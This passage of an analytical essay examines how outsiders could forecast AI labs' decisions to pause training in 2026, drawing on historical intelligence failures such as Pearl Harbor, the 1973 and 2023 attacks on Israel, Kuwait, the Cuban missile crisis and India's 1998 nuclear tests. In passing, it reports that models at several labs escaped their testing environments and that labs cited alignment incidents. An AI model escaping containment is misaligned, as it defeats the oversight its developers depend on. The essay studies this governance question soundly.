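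Some public signs preceded the delay. On 12 September Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that the industry "must slow the pace" at which it improves models. Weeks before the November essay, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). More than 100 protesters gathered outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day the company went public, and a coalition organised by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety declared that Anthropic was not a safe lab. Over the final weekend, rumours circulated that Anthropic's AI had found ways to defeat encryption. The company did not confirm them, and some experts thought they were overblown.

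None of these pointed specifically to a postponed training run. Staff transfers would have been more informative. Nolan reports that Anthropic had in recent months moved dozens of technical staff, mainly from RL, pre-training and the teams that run its models, to alignment and security work, and was moving more than 100 others. But Amodei disclosed those moves in the same essay as the delay, too late for a forecaster to use them.

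Some readers suspected that the safety explanation was a cover, as some had after OpenAI's August pause. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had finished pre-training one set of models and would now spend its computing power on the later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that a false claim this public would provoke a whistleblower. The risk of exposure gives the announcement some credibility, but only if an employee knows the original schedule and is willing to speak.

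### How long each decision stayed private

The dates in the table are the labs' own where they gave any. The others are bounds worked out from the durations they published.

| Decision | Lab | Taken | Disclosed | Disclosure lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discard three days of Mythos Preview's RL | Anthropic | February | 31 August | 6 to 7 months |
| Restrict Mythos Preview to partners | Anthropic | 24 February to 7 April | 7 April | Up to 42 days |
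| Freeze changes to RL environments | Anthropic | April | 31 August | 4 to 5 months |
| Put Fable 5 on general sale | Anthropic | Undated | 9 June | Unknown |
| Pause RL for two weeks | OpenAI | By 4 August | 18 August | At least 14 days |
| Pause Astra work below the new security standard | OpenAI | 6 or 7 August | 7 August | Under a day |
| Pause higher-risk RL environments | Anthropic | By about 10 August | 31 August | About 3 weeks or more |
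| Restart the largest RL run | OpenAI | 28 August | 1 September | 4 days |
| Postpone pre-training to January | Anthropic | "Recently" | 30 November | Probably days or weeks |
| Hold back general releases; limit one model's internal use | Anthropic | Undated | 30 November | Unknown |

Outsiders took longest to learn of decisions about how Anthropic ran its training. A company can't restrict a model to partners for long without someone noticing it, but it can discard three days of training and nobody outside will ever know unless it tells them. Among decisions about internal work, the exception was OpenAI's decision on Astra, which became public very quickly. OpenAI had a published framework with a named threshold and was about to bring in government agencies and outside testers, so the news would have been hard to contain anyway.

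The length of a pause looks easier to predict than its start. OpenAI stopped RL on its newest models for two weeks and held its largest run for longer. Anthropic restricted RL environments for several weeks and planned to delay pre-training by at least six. A forecaster who knows that a pause has begun should therefore expect it to last weeks rather than many months. The forecast should allow generously for extensions, because Anthropic's November delay was still running in early December and some of its RL environments had no published date for returning to use.

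### Incidents, thresholds and leaders' statements

The July incidents were the best public evidence available beforehand of the two RL pauses. OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face attack before 30 July, so anyone who reasoned that a company in that position would stop some training could have inferred the pauses almost three weeks before OpenAI confirmed them. In the terms used earlier, that person would have been guessing a secret more than forecasting a mystery, since OpenAI may well have paused already. The guess would still have been useful, because a regulator who made it could have called OpenAI and asked.

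Incidents also appear to give false alarms when used to predict pauses. Johnson lists Google and Meta among the companies whose models escaped testing environments over the summer, but when Nolan compared the labs on 2 September, only OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed a pause. With disclosed pauses at only two of the four labs, the pattern is much weaker than the OpenAI and Anthropic cases alone suggest. Google and Meta may have continued training, or they may have paused without disclosing it.

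Written thresholds predicted one decision well. OpenAI's rule on Critical models led to a partial pause on Astra within a day. But to forecast that pause, an outsider would also have had to estimate the chance that a test would trigger the rule. If in July an outsider had put the chance of a possibly Critical test result in August at 10 percent, and the chance that OpenAI would respond with a pause at 90 percent, the combined forecast would have been 9 percent, with nearly all the uncertainty coming from the test. No published threshold required the other holds. In November Anthropic acted on a higher standard that it had only recently set for itself.

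Leaders' statements had a mixed record. Anthropic's position in mid-August was evidence against a pause, although one was probably in progress. Amodei's September essay did suggest that a delay like the one in November might come. However, the essay called for the whole industry to slow down and did not commit Anthropic to postponing anything alone. It also gave no date, and the delay became public 79 days later. Anthropic had made a similar appeal before. Fudan University describes an earlier proposal for leading labs to slow or pause frontier training together, and notes its strict limitations. A forecaster who expected a unilateral pause soon after each appeal would have waited a long time.

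Amodei's November essay shows how little a general statement can reveal about a particular decision. He calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" and also announces a postponed training run. These positions are consistent because he objects to a general halt, and the delay concerned one model at one company. But someone who had read only his objection would have wrongly predicted that the training run would go ahead on schedule.

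OpenAI's record before August is just as ambiguous. It had endorsed "Pacing the Frontier", the July open letter in which more than 1,100 lab employees asked the US government to help build a way of slowing frontier development. Nolan reports that some in the industry credited the letter with the pauses that followed. But the incidents had prompted the letter, and OpenAI began shutting down risky research work immediately after the attack. The letter may have made the pause easier to continue or announce, but it probably adds little for a forecaster who already knows about the incident.

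On this evidence, incidents deserve somewhat more weight than statements in judging whether a lab has paused RL. The evidence includes only one delay to pre-training, which followed a statement and not an incident, so it can't show which is the better sign of such delays. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, told Nolan that pacing should be "predictable, verifiable" and not ad hoc. As long as it is ad hoc, even a forecaster who weighs incidents and statements sensibly will miss many of the decisions.

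### The pauses that stayed secret

Outsiders know about all these cases because a lab chose to describe them. This distorts the record, though a forecaster can partly correct for it. The best evidence of this distortion is Anthropic's February and April decisions, which it disclosed in a post about the July incidents as background on its efforts to prevent them. Without those incidents, Anthropic might never have mentioned the decisions. On 7 August, Constantin suggested that OpenAI's slowdown might be the first of its kind. An outsider counting earlier interventions in training that day would have missed both Anthropic decisions and the RL pause that OpenAI had not yet announced.

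Selective disclosure can also make incidents look more predictive of pauses than they are. Suppose there are ten pauses, five after publicly known incidents and five after worrying results that only the company saw. Journalists and customers ask what a company has done about a public incident, so labs might disclose four of the first five pauses but only one of the others. Outsiders would see five pauses, four of them after incidents, and conclude that 80 percent of pauses follow incidents, when the true figure is 50 percent.

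Labs also rarely announce that they considered stopping and decided against it. To estimate how much an incident or a bad test result raises the chance of a pause, a forecaster needs to know how often executives saw one and kept training. Anthropic came unusually close to disclosing such a decision in its August report, which included criticisms by its own model, Claude. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, one criticism noted that senior people had argued both ways over whether to raise the company's stated risk level. But Anthropic redacted in full an incident that Claude judged among the most informative about the alignment of the company's models.

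In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) was impressed by how much the company had voluntarily revealed, and considered the report mildly good news, assuming Anthropic was not "silently omitting the worst of it". A commentary on the later August post, *Anthropic has some alignment problems*, contends that Anthropic had previously done more than other labs to pace itself internally. If so, the table may list more decisions by Anthropic partly because of real caution. The reason may equally be that Anthropic writes more about itself, and nothing in the public record distinguishes between these explanations.

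Labs may now have less incentive to keep pauses secret. Anthropic's shares closed 15.9 percent higher on the day it announced the pre-training delay. Other news could have contributed to the rise, and one trading day is weak evidence, but executives at other labs will have noticed that investors did not punish a pause. Labs with listed shares may now disclose more of their pauses.

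## Strategic surprise: why warnings failed although evidence existed

Outsiders knew about the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face weeks before they learned that OpenAI had paused some of its training in response. Historians of war have studied a version of this problem called strategic surprise, in which another party makes a major move that the victim was unprepared for, although evidence of it often existed. Historians disagree about whether the usual cause is confusing information, poor judgement or a lack of information. The answer affects whether a government that watches AI labs should put its effort into learning more or into acting on what it already knows.

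### Pearl Harbor and three explanations

By late 1941 American codebreakers were reading Japan's diplomatic messages. On 27 November the US Navy sent its Pacific commanders a "war warning" that named the Philippines and other possible targets in Southeast Asia. Ten days later, Japanese aircraft attacked the American fleet at Pearl Harbor in Hawaii.

Roberta Wohlstetter, in *Pearl Harbor* (1962), explained the surprise by distinguishing true signals from the noise around them. Several agencies each held part of the evidence. Some of it got lost among signs that Japan would move south or into Siberia, bureaucracy delayed some, and secrecy rules kept some from the people who needed it. In September 1941, Tokyo asked its consulate in Honolulu to report where ships were moored in the harbour. This looked like target selection after the attack, but at the time it was one of many Japanese requests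 about many ports. The book's foreword warns of "a poverty of expectations", the habit of watching for a few familiar dangers whether or not they are likely.

In *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978), the political scientist Richard Betts put more of the blame on leaders. He argued that they often hear a correct estimate and dismiss it, so a failure of intelligence can't be separated from a failure of policy. He also doubted that any reform would remove the problem. If analysts always report the worst case, for example, they raise so many alarms that leaders stop listening.

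Yugoslavia is an example of what Betts meant. In October 1990, American intelligence agencies predicted that the country would stop functioning as a federal state within a year and probably break up within two. Slovenia and Croatia declared independence the following June. According to the CIA's *Unheeded Warning of War*, the estimate was clear and right, but policymakers ignored it.

Critics of both accounts reply that in some cases the victim lacked the decisive information. Japan's carriers kept radio silence on their way to Hawaii, and Tokyo didn't tell its diplomats in Washington where the carriers were going. Even a perfect reading of the diplomatic messages would have shown that war was close, but not where Japan would attack.

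### Israel in October 1973

Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on 6 October 1973, during the fast of Yom Kippur. Israeli intelligence had assumed that Egypt would not start a war until it had long-range warplanes that could strike Israel's home front, and that Syria would not fight without Egypt. *Golda Meir* (Shai, 2020) describes a second assumption, that Israel's army deterred both countries. As long as Egypt lacked the planes, analysts who accepted this reasoning had to explain every troop movement as something other than preparation for war. But Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, planned only to cross the Suez Canal and take a strip about 10 kilometres wide, which didn't require bombing Israeli cities.

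Earlier alarms had also made the Israelis harder to convince. Israel State Archives' *December 1972* describes a meeting that Prime Minister Golda Meir called on 1 December 1972, after a series of worrying reports. Her defence minister, Moshe Dayan, thought Egypt planned to renew the fighting early in 1973, though probably only with local shooting. The fighting did not resume then. In the spring the army raised its readiness after further warnings, and again no war came. Eli Zeira, the head of Military Intelligence, had thought war unlikely, and the lack of war seemed to prove him right.

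Despite the noise in the intelligence, five of the six senior analysts of Egypt and Syria in Zeira's research division thought by 5 October that war was certain or highly likely. The political and military leaders who relied on the division did not know this. The same day, Zeira told the General Staff that the chance of imminent war was "lower than low", as The Times of Israel reported when the army declassified papers from the war.

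The warning that changed leaders' minds came from Ashraf Marwan, a confidant of Sadat who was spying for Israel. About a day and a half before the attack, Marwan's handler sent an urgent telegram from London asking for a meeting with Zvi Zamir, head of the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service. Zamir's aide later testified that he had understood the telegram as a warning of war, but according to *Declassified Yom Kippur war papers reveal failures*, the warning was not passed on. Marwan had wrongly predicted war before, so when they met, Zamir worried that this was another false alarm. The Daily Beast's *The Egyptian Spy Who Saved Israel in the Yom Kippur War* adds that Marwan had learned of the attack only a few hours earlier.

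Meir's military secretary woke her at 03:50 on 6 October with Marwan's warning, which put the chance of an attack that evening at 99 percent, leaving 1 percent for Sadat to change his mind. According to Israel State Archives' *War with Egypt and Syria breaks out*, the chief of staff wanted to call up most of the fighting reserves and strike first, while Dayan wanted a partial call-up and no strike. Meir chose the larger call-up but decided against striking, because Israel would need American help and couldn't risk looking like the aggressor. Her ministers expected war at 18:00 and were still discussing it when the sirens sounded at 14:00. Israel had about ten hours of lead time, four fewer than Meir had expected and too few to get the reserves to the front.

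Some dispute that a fixed assumption caused the failure. The Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *Was Groupthink Responsible for Israel’s Surprise in the 1973 War* accuses the Agranat Commission, the official inquiry, of using the idea to justify blaming intelligence officers. It points out that one member had asked Meir's confidants about a cabinet post just before agreeing to serve. The accusation is a good reason to be careful with the commission's explanation, but Zeira did dismiss the danger one day before the war, when most of his own specialists took it seriously.

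### Kuwait in 1990

Charles Allen was the CIA's National Intelligence Officer for Warning. He had a tiny staff, and his job was to warn of crises before they happened. On 17 July 1990 Saddam Hussein, the president of Iraq, publicly threatened Kuwait over its oil production, and within days Iraq's best divisions were arriving near the border. On 23 July a British officer driving from Kuwait City to Baghdad counted 3,000 vehicles carrying military supplies toward Kuwait. Allen reasoned that a country so short of money would not disrupt its economy for a bluff. On 25 July he issued a "warning of war" that put the chance of an attack at 60 percent.

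On the morning of 1 August, satellite photographs showed that Iraq had moved tanks and artillery closer to the border overnight and flown ground-attack aircraft to southern airfields. Allen raised his estimate to at least 70 percent. He drove to the White House to tell Richard Haass, the president's chief Middle East adviser, that Iraq would attack by the end of the day, and he had a senior general pulled out of a meeting to hear the same warning. Iraq invaded that night. *The Generals' War* (Gordon and Trainor, 1995) traces how almost everyone Allen warned had found a reason to doubt him.

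Allen had already told the White House in February and March 1990 that a Soviet crackdown on Lithuania was imminent, and none came. The warning may have been early rather than baseless, since Soviet troops attacked civilians in Vilnius in January 1991, but that summer officials could only count it as a false alarm. Allen had also made enemies by working out that Oliver North, a White House aide, was diverting money from secret arms sales to Iran.

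Allen's warnings contradicted a prediction and also implied that the administration's policy towards Iraq had failed. The administration was trying to moderate Saddam's behaviour through trade and diplomacy, on the assumption that Iraq was exhausted after its long war with Iran. That assumption was supported by a 1989 intelligence estimate, which the agencies considered so uncontroversial that they approved it by telephone.

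Leaders who knew Saddam personally also told President George H. W. Bush not to worry. Bruce Riedel, who was at the CIA during the crisis, recalled in Brookings' *The Kuwait Crisis 25 Years Later* (2015) that Bush trusted the reassurances of Egypt's president, the kings of Saudi Arabia and Jordan, and even the Kuwaitis over his own intelligence specialists. Many officials believed that one Arab state would never invade another. They thought Iraq had deployed its troops to extract money from Kuwait, or at most to seize an oil field and some islands.

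Some doubters had better reasons. Three days before the invasion, Pat Lang, an analyst at the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), wrote that Iraq's force was too large for a bluff. Bob Woodward's book *The Commanders* recounts that Colin Powell, the top US military officer, took this as a personal opinion, because Iraq still lacked the munitions, communications and air support for an invasion. It was sensible to ask for that evidence, but the aircraft reached the southern airfields only the night before Allen's final warning, so anyone who waited for them had less than a day to respond.

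A 60 percent chance of war would have justified some modest precautions. Military planners had suggested speeding up an aircraft carrier already on its way to the region, moving supply ships towards Saudi Arabia or sending fighter aircraft. The administration did none of these. It sent two refuelling planes to the United Arab Emirates at that country's request, and on 28 July Bush sent Saddam a friendly message. Officials focused on whether they believed Allen, rather than on what was worth doing if he had a fair chance of being right.

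The invasion was less obvious beforehand than it seems in hindsight. *When Will We Listen?* (Mitzel, 1997) argues from Saddam's speeches and the Iraqi press that analysts should have considered it nearly certain by 17 July, but Mitzel chose those passages already knowing what had happened. In April, Saddam had also threatened to burn half of Israel if it attacked Iraq, and the Mossad read that as deterrence. An analyst who took all his threats literally would have predicted wars that he did not start that summer. Allen told Mitzel that the speeches were not a defining part of his analysis, which relied mainly on photographs of the troops.

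Riedel thinks the deeper problem was a lack of human sources. The United States had "zero agents in Iraq", so nobody could report even a rumour from Saddam's circle. This is the best evidence from the case that surprise comes from missing information. An agent close to Saddam might have convinced Bush where the photographs did not, although Allen reached the right answer without one. Margaret Thatcher, Britain's prime minister at the time, later said the failure was less in gathering intelligence than in assessing it, and admitted that wishful thinking had played some part.

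### Israel in October 2023

On 7 October 2023 Hamas, the armed group that ruled Gaza, broke through the border fence, killed about 1,200 people and took around 250 hostages. Israel had held a version of Hamas's plan for the attack, which Israeli officers called "Jericho Wall", for more than a year. According to DW's account of an Israeli army inquiry, the plan was to launch a surprise attack on the division that guarded the border and to take hostages, and Hamas had considered carrying it out as early as May 2021, before Israeli intelligence knew about it.

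Reports differ on when Israel obtained the detailed plan. All Israel News gives August 2022, but ynetnews describes a General Staff meeting on 27 July 2022 at which a senior officer ordered preparations based on it, so the army must have had it by then. No action followed. Officers judged, wrongly as the army later admitted, that the attack was beyond Hamas's ability. *Israeli military admits failure to anticipate Hamas attack* (Sasipornkarn, 2025) reports the inquiry's finding that the military had grossly underestimated what Hamas could do.

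In November 2025 a panel under Sami Turgeman, a retired general, published its review of 25 internal army inquiries. According to JNS's *Doctrine of deterrence enabled IDF blindness*, the panel concluded that the surprise did not come from a lack of information, and that intelligence already available "could and should have led to an alert". The panel listed the failure to engage with Jericho Wall as a separate cause, alongside poor intelligence and a mistaken idea of the threat. Wohlstetter's account fits this case less well than Betts's, because senior officers had discussed the plan, so it wasn't a faint signal among many others.

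But Israel did lack some crucial information. ynetnews' *'Jericho Wall'* reports findings, presented to a later inquiry under another retired general, Roni Numa, that Hamas had come close to attacking at least twice before, around the spring holidays of 2022 and 2023. Neither the army's intelligence branch nor the Shin Bet, Israel's domestic security service, noticed at the time. The stolen plan, a secret in the terms used earlier, showed what an attack would look like but not whether Hamas had decided to carry it out, which remained a mystery.

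Israel had studied the 1973 surprise attack for fifty years and had set up a unit inside Military Intelligence to argue against prevailing estimates. In *50 years and one day*, Milshtein (2026) nonetheless finds the same groupthink, contempt for the enemy and overconfidence in technology before the attacks of 1973 and 2023. This fits Betts's pessimism about reform, though we can't tell from one repeated failure how many other attacks the reforms helped prevent.

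The explanation may still change. Turgeman's panel found that the army had never examined how it handled intelligence in the years before the attack, according to i24NEWS's *IDF review panel*, and in July 2026 Numa was still investigating why officers had misunderstood the plan. The army has mostly been investigating itself. *Will Israelis ever find out what failures led to October 7 rampage?* (Helm, 2026) reports that Israel was still waiting for a state commission of inquiry three years after the attack, and that critics feared evidence would be lost. Herzi Halevi, the army's chief of staff at the time of the attack, has also called for a state commission. In The Jerusalem Post's *Former IDF chief*, he describes the attack as a preventable failure and rejects claims of betrayal from within.

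### Warnings that look wrong because they worked

These cases are famous because the warnings failed. Grabo observes in *Warning Intelligence* (1987) that the public probably associates warning with disasters such as Pearl Harbor. Successes are harder to recognise, because a good warning can prevent the event it predicts. The American warnings before Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine are an exception, because Russia attacked anyway and showed they were right.

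Marwan's warning could easily have been counted as wrong because it prevented the attack. The Times of Israel's *Mossad head warned* reports that Zamir suggested in his telegram that Israel might avert war by making the plan public. If Israel had done so and Sadat had called off the attack, Marwan's 99 percent forecast would have received a Brier score of 0.98, almost the worst possible, and Zamir would have had even more reason to doubt Marwan's next report.

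Iraq claimed Kuwait in 1961, British troops arrived within days, and no invasion followed. Mitzel concludes that Britain read the threat correctly and acted before Iraq could invade. Gordon and Trainor write that Kuwait asked for protection before Iraq had mounted any military threat. Nobody can observe what Iraq would have done without the British troops, so the deployment can be counted as either a successful warning or a false alarm.

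Warnings that are merely early have a similar problem. If an Israeli analyst had predicted a Hamas attack for Passover 2022, colleagues would have trusted the analyst less after the holiday passed quietly. Only documents and other intelligence gathered during the war showed how close Hamas had come to attacking then. People who track the accuracy of warnings therefore need to reassess apparent false alarms when new evidence emerges, but they seldom have an incentive to do so.

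Institutions also cite their past forecasts selectively. On its website, the DIA writes that it forecast the invasion of Kuwait years in advance, citing a scenario it drew up in 1988. A chronology hosted by the Federation of American Scientists includes a later DIA assessment that Iraq was unlikely to attack Kuwait because it wanted to protect its moderate image. An agency that produces both a scenario and a contrary estimate can claim afterwards to have foreseen either outcome.

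The historical record is a poor guide to how often warnings are right. Historians who start from a disaster will nearly always find neglected evidence. To judge whether that evidence was reliable, they would also have to count how often similar troop movements, threats and agents' reports occurred when no attack followed.

### How far AI labs resemble hostile states

Decisions at a frontier lab share some of the features that made these attacks hard to predict. A few people decide in private, and they can change their minds late. Marwan allowed a 1 percent chance that Sadat would change his mind. Even a forecaster who obtained a draft launch plan would have to allow for the chief executive doing the same, and the chance is probably much higher than 1 percent. Notice can also be very short, as it was with OpenAI's pause on Astra.

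Outsiders can also hold fixed assumptions about labs. Someone convinced in early 2026 that commercial pressure would lead labs to bring every finished model to market would have explained away any sign that Mythos Preview was different. Outsiders also watch schedules and launches because these are familiar, and this poverty of expectations may partly explain why nobody noticed Anthropic's April freeze on changes to training tasks.

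But labs are not enemies of the public, which makes the forecaster's job easier. Israel could not ask Sadat about his plans and expect a truthful answer, whereas a regulator can question a lab, and the law can require the lab to hand over documents and punish it for lying. A lab employee can resign and talk to a reporter, with some damage to their career and perhaps the loss of shares in the company, while an Iraqi officer who revealed the invasion plan would have risked execution. Missing information is therefore easier to get from labs than it was from Iraq, though employees can reveal only what executives have told them or what they can see for themselves.

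Labs also publish far more than armies do, but this helps less than one might hope because the extra documents add noise of the kind Wohlstetter described as well as true signals. Even a long report can leave readers with the wrong impression, as Anthropic's did in August.

Acting on a warning about a lab is also usually much easier than acting on a warning of war. Mobilising an army disrupts a whole economy and can provoke the war it is meant to prevent. Asking a lab about its internal models takes almost no effort, so a government can reasonably ask on weak evidence. False alarms would still reduce trust somewhat, especially in a campaign group that raised them publicly, but a regulator could raise many in private without losing much.

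Better access would not stop leaders from dismissing a correct warning. In 1990 the Bush administration had based its policy on Saddam becoming more moderate, and it listened to people who said he would. A government that relies on AI companies for economic growth or military advantage has a similar reason to accept their reassurances.

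## Reading leaders' intentions: the record of intelligence estimates

By the summer of 1962, American intelligence agencies knew that the Soviet Union was shipping large quantities of arms to Cuba, but not whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would also send nuclear missiles. Predicting which of a few options a known person will choose is a narrower task than warning of a surprise attack, and it is close to what forecasters of lab decisions do. Intelligence agencies have left a fairly full record of such predictions because governments investigate the failures and eventually declassify some of the papers.

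### Missiles in Cuba

On 19 September, the agencies jointly concluded in the CIA's *The Military Buildup in Cuba* (1962) that Moscow mainly wanted to protect Fidel Castro's government from an American attempt to overthrow it. They judged that medium-range missiles in Cuba would give the Soviet Union a considerable military advantage, but that installing them would be "incompatible with Soviet practice to date" and would show a much greater willingness to take risks. They thought a submarine base was more likely. On 14 October, an American U-2 spy plane photographed missile sites there.

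John McCone, the director of the CIA, had suspected since August that missiles were coming to Cuba. He dated his first warning to 10 August in a chronology he wrote just after the crisis, the *Memorandum prepared by McCone, October 31*. On 23 August he asked President Kennedy and his advisers why Cuba needed so many anti-aircraft missiles, unless they were there to hide something larger from American planes. He then continued the argument by cable from his honeymoon in France. According to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the cables, the CIA's analysts replied that other explanations for the air defences were more reasonable. On 20 September McCone argued that a missile base would strengthen Moscow's bargaining position everywhere else, so the Soviets "might take unexpected risks" to get one.

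McCone treated the air defences as what scholars of international relations call a costly signal, an act that would be expensive for someone without the intention it suggests. But the analysts' explanation also accounted for the expense, since air defences would help Castro survive an attack. The expense showed that Moscow cared a great deal about Cuba, which McCone and the analysts already believed.

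*The Perils of Analysis* (Smith 2007) cites a scholarly study that found no interesting general lesson in McCone's dissent. That seems too dismissive, because McCone used his view to argue for more reconnaissance, even though he called it a hunch and one of his September cables predicted short-range missiles. On 4 October he complained that no plane had covered the western end of Cuba for over a month, partly because the secretary of state feared losing one. The flight he then helped to secure crossed western Cuba and found the missiles.

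### Could a sound estimate have been wrong?

Sherman Kent, who headed the board responsible for the estimate, defended it two years later in *A Crucial Estimate Relived* (Kent, 1964). He wrote that analysts had collected more than a thousand reports from observers in Cuba, of which the CIA's inspector general found only eight that could be related to offensive missiles. Kent thought that at most three of those should have given the analysts pause, and none had arrived by 19 September. Lacking direct evidence, the analysts relied on precedent. Soviet leaders had been cautious in earlier crises, and the analysts assumed that Moscow knew Americans were furious about Castro.

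Kent argued that analysts can usually predict a foreign leader who is sane, cannot decide entirely alone, understands the country's traditional interests and is well informed. He thought almost no method would predict a leader who departs from this description and makes a disastrous choice. The analysts missed Khrushchev's decision to put missiles in Cuba, Kent wrote, because they "could not believe that Khrushchev could make a mistake". Since Khrushchev backed down within two weeks of the missiles' discovery, Kent felt that events had partly vindicated the analysts' reading of the situation.

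This defence is partly right. If the chance of missiles really was 15 percent, "unlikely" was the correct word, and one bad outcome can't show otherwise. The claim that Khrushchev acted against his own interest is weaker. Smith explains that Khrushchev feared an American invasion of Cuba and calculated that the United States would not dare to act against the missiles once they were operational. The analysts had therefore identified his aim correctly but failed to consider that he might think missiles would achieve it. That belief was not obviously foolish, because he came out of the crisis with an American promise not to invade.

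A forecaster can allow for a leader's mistakes without predicting any particular one. Suppose an analyst in September 1962 thought it 80 percent likely that Khrushchev understood how Washington would react to missiles in Cuba. The analyst put the chance that he would send them at 5 percent if he understood and 60 percent if he did not. The overall forecast would be 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.6, or 16 percent, and three-quarters of it would come from the possibility that Khrushchev was misinformed. An analyst who assumed that Khrushchev understood would report 5 percent. Smith finds no sign that Kent's analysts checked that assumption.

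The board's habits also made the estimate slow to change. Kent explained that the board would not normally reopen an estimate just to turn a "probably" into an "almost certainly". He thought the reports of early October justified no more than softer wording. A reader who wanted to know whether the danger had risen from, say, 10 percent to 30 percent would have had to work it out from the daily reports.

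### What leaders notice and what analysts count

McCone and his analysts had seen the same shipments. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (Yarhi-Milo, 2013) examines why people who watch the same adversary disagree, drawing on about 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports. It tests three explanations of what persuaded leaders and intelligence agencies that an adversary was expansionist, merely opportunistic, or content with the status quo.

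Under the behaviour thesis, observers judge an adversary by actions, other than arming, that permanently use up resources or restrict what the state can do later, such as invading a country, withdrawing from one or signing an arms treaty. Statements that do neither carry no information, because a leader with any intention could make them. Under the capabilities thesis, observers look at the size and growth of the adversary's forces. Yarhi-Milo proposed a third explanation, the selective attention thesis, in which the evidence people notice depends on who they are. Leaders favour evidence that fits their existing beliefs or that is vivid, especially their own impressions from meetings. Intelligence agencies favour evidence on the subject they know best, usually weapons.

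In each of three cases, she checked whether people's assessments changed when the evidence central to each thesis changed, and whether they cited that evidence when explaining their views.

The first case was President Jimmy Carter's view of the Soviet Union. In 1978 Soviet and Cuban forces helped Ethiopia's government fight off Somalia. Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, thought this was part of a larger Soviet plan, while Cyrus Vance, the secretary of state, thought the Soviets were exploiting an opportunity. Carter wavered between the two views until the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979, which he said changed his opinion of Soviet goals more than anything else in his time in office. He had met the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, six months earlier and believed they had reached an understanding, so he took the invasion partly as a personal betrayal. Vance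 still thought its main motive was defensive. None of the three cited the Soviet military build-up to explain his view of Soviet intentions, though the intelligence agencies relied on it heavily.

The second case, the end of the Cold War, should have been easy for the behaviour thesis to explain. Mikhail Gorbachev accepted unequal cuts in intermediate-range missiles, began withdrawing from Afghanistan and proposed competitive elections. By mid-1988 President Ronald Reagan and his secretary of state, George Shultz, had concluded that Soviet intentions had changed. Gorbachev's actions influenced Reagan, but so did four summit meetings and small favours, such as exit permits for people whose names Reagan had given him. Caspar Weinberger, Reagan's defence secretary until late 1987, gave no weight to any of it. The intelligence agencies kept counting Soviet weapons and did not revise their view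 until mid-1989. Five days after the fall of the Berlin Wall, they were still warning of a possible unprovoked attack on Western Europe.

In the third case, Neville Chamberlain, Britain's prime minister, met Adolf Hitler in September 1938 and came away thinking that "here was a man who could be relied upon". He held this view until the following March, when Germany occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia, breaking Hitler's personal assurance to him. Robert Vansittart, the senior official at the Foreign Office, had concluded by mid-1934 that Hitler was determined to expand in Eastern Europe. His evidence included Germany's actions as well as Hitler's writings and daily German speeches and broadcasts.

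Yarhi-Milo found strong support for selective attention and mixed support for the other two theses. Costly actions mattered, but observers often drew opposite conclusions from the same action. All three cases involve Western democracies judging undemocratic rivals, and she deliberately did not assess who was right, so the study covers which evidence persuades people, not which is reliable. Later events showed that Reagan's impression of Gorbachev was broadly right and Chamberlain's of Hitler disastrously wrong, although both men relied on the same kind of evidence. The intelligence agencies' preference for evidence about weapons helped them little either. George Tenet, a later CIA director, remarked that intelligence agencies are much better at "counting heads" than at working out what people are thinking.

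### India's nuclear tests

Vansittart's success suggests that analysts shouldn't ignore what leaders announce to their own followers. In 1998 American analysts also had such an announcement to weigh. The Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP), a Hindu nationalist party, had promised in its election manifesto to "exercise the option to induct nuclear weapons", and in March it took office at the head of a coalition. On 11 May India began a series of underground nuclear tests, its first since 1974, and American intelligence had given no warning.

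The promise was less clear at the time than it looks now. According to *U.S. Intelligence and India's Nuclear Tests* (Best, 1998), every major Indian party was committed to keeping a nuclear option, and the new prime minister, Atal Behari Vajpayee, had a reputation as a moderate. The manifesto mentioned neither a test nor a date. After the American ambassador to the United Nations raised the subject in New Delhi on 14 April, Indian leaders indicated that they were unlikely to act hastily and that a full review of security policy was under way.

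In fact, Vajpayee had already told his scientists to fix a date. Nuclear Weapon Archive's *India is now a nuclear weapons state* dates that conversation to 9 April, when the scientists told him they needed 30 days. India's president had not been told, and the planners had to work around his trip abroad. From 9 April a spy could have discovered the plan, but learning of the order would have given at most about a month's warning.

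Indian leaders had also learned how to hide the preparations. In late 1995 American satellites had spotted activity at the test site. Washington's protests probably helped to stop a test, but India also learned from them what the satellites could see. According to press reports collected by the Federation of American Scientists (1998), tyre tracks in the desert vanished quickly, and daytime heat of up to 50°C interfered with infrared sensors. Recent satellite pictures had shown nothing unusual, so none of the analysts who studied images of India were on alert the night the first clear signs appeared (Diamond, *India able to evade satellites*, 1998).

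Tenet asked David Jeremiah, a retired admiral, to find out what had gone wrong. At a press conference (CIA, 1998), Jeremiah blamed an assumption, shared by analysts and policymakers, that the BJP "would behave as we behave". Intelligence analysts call this error mirror imaging. Americans expected politicians to drop awkward campaign promises once in office, and they could not see why India would give up economic benefits by testing. Jeremiah thought the BJP had been in a hurry because its previous government had lasted only 13 days. The assumption also affected the satellite watch, because agencies that thought a test unlikely had little reason to take analysts away from other countries. When asked how much of the surprise was an American failure and how much an Indian success, Jeremiah said "about equal".

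Some of the Indian officials who reassured the Americans may have been sincere, since Jeremiah had seen evidence that not all of India's leadership knew about the plan. An expert judge of character could have correctly concluded that such an official was honest and still got the forecast wrong.

Jeremiah recommended bringing in outside experts and people who would argue against the prevailing view. This might help, but a respected outside scholar quoted by Best wrote in the spring of 1998 that the BJP was unlikely to go "openly nuclear". The diagnosis was not new either. According to the National Security Archive's *U.S. Intelligence and the Indian Bomb*, the official explanations for missing India's 1974 and 1998 tests were "strikingly similar".

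### Ukraine, 2021–22

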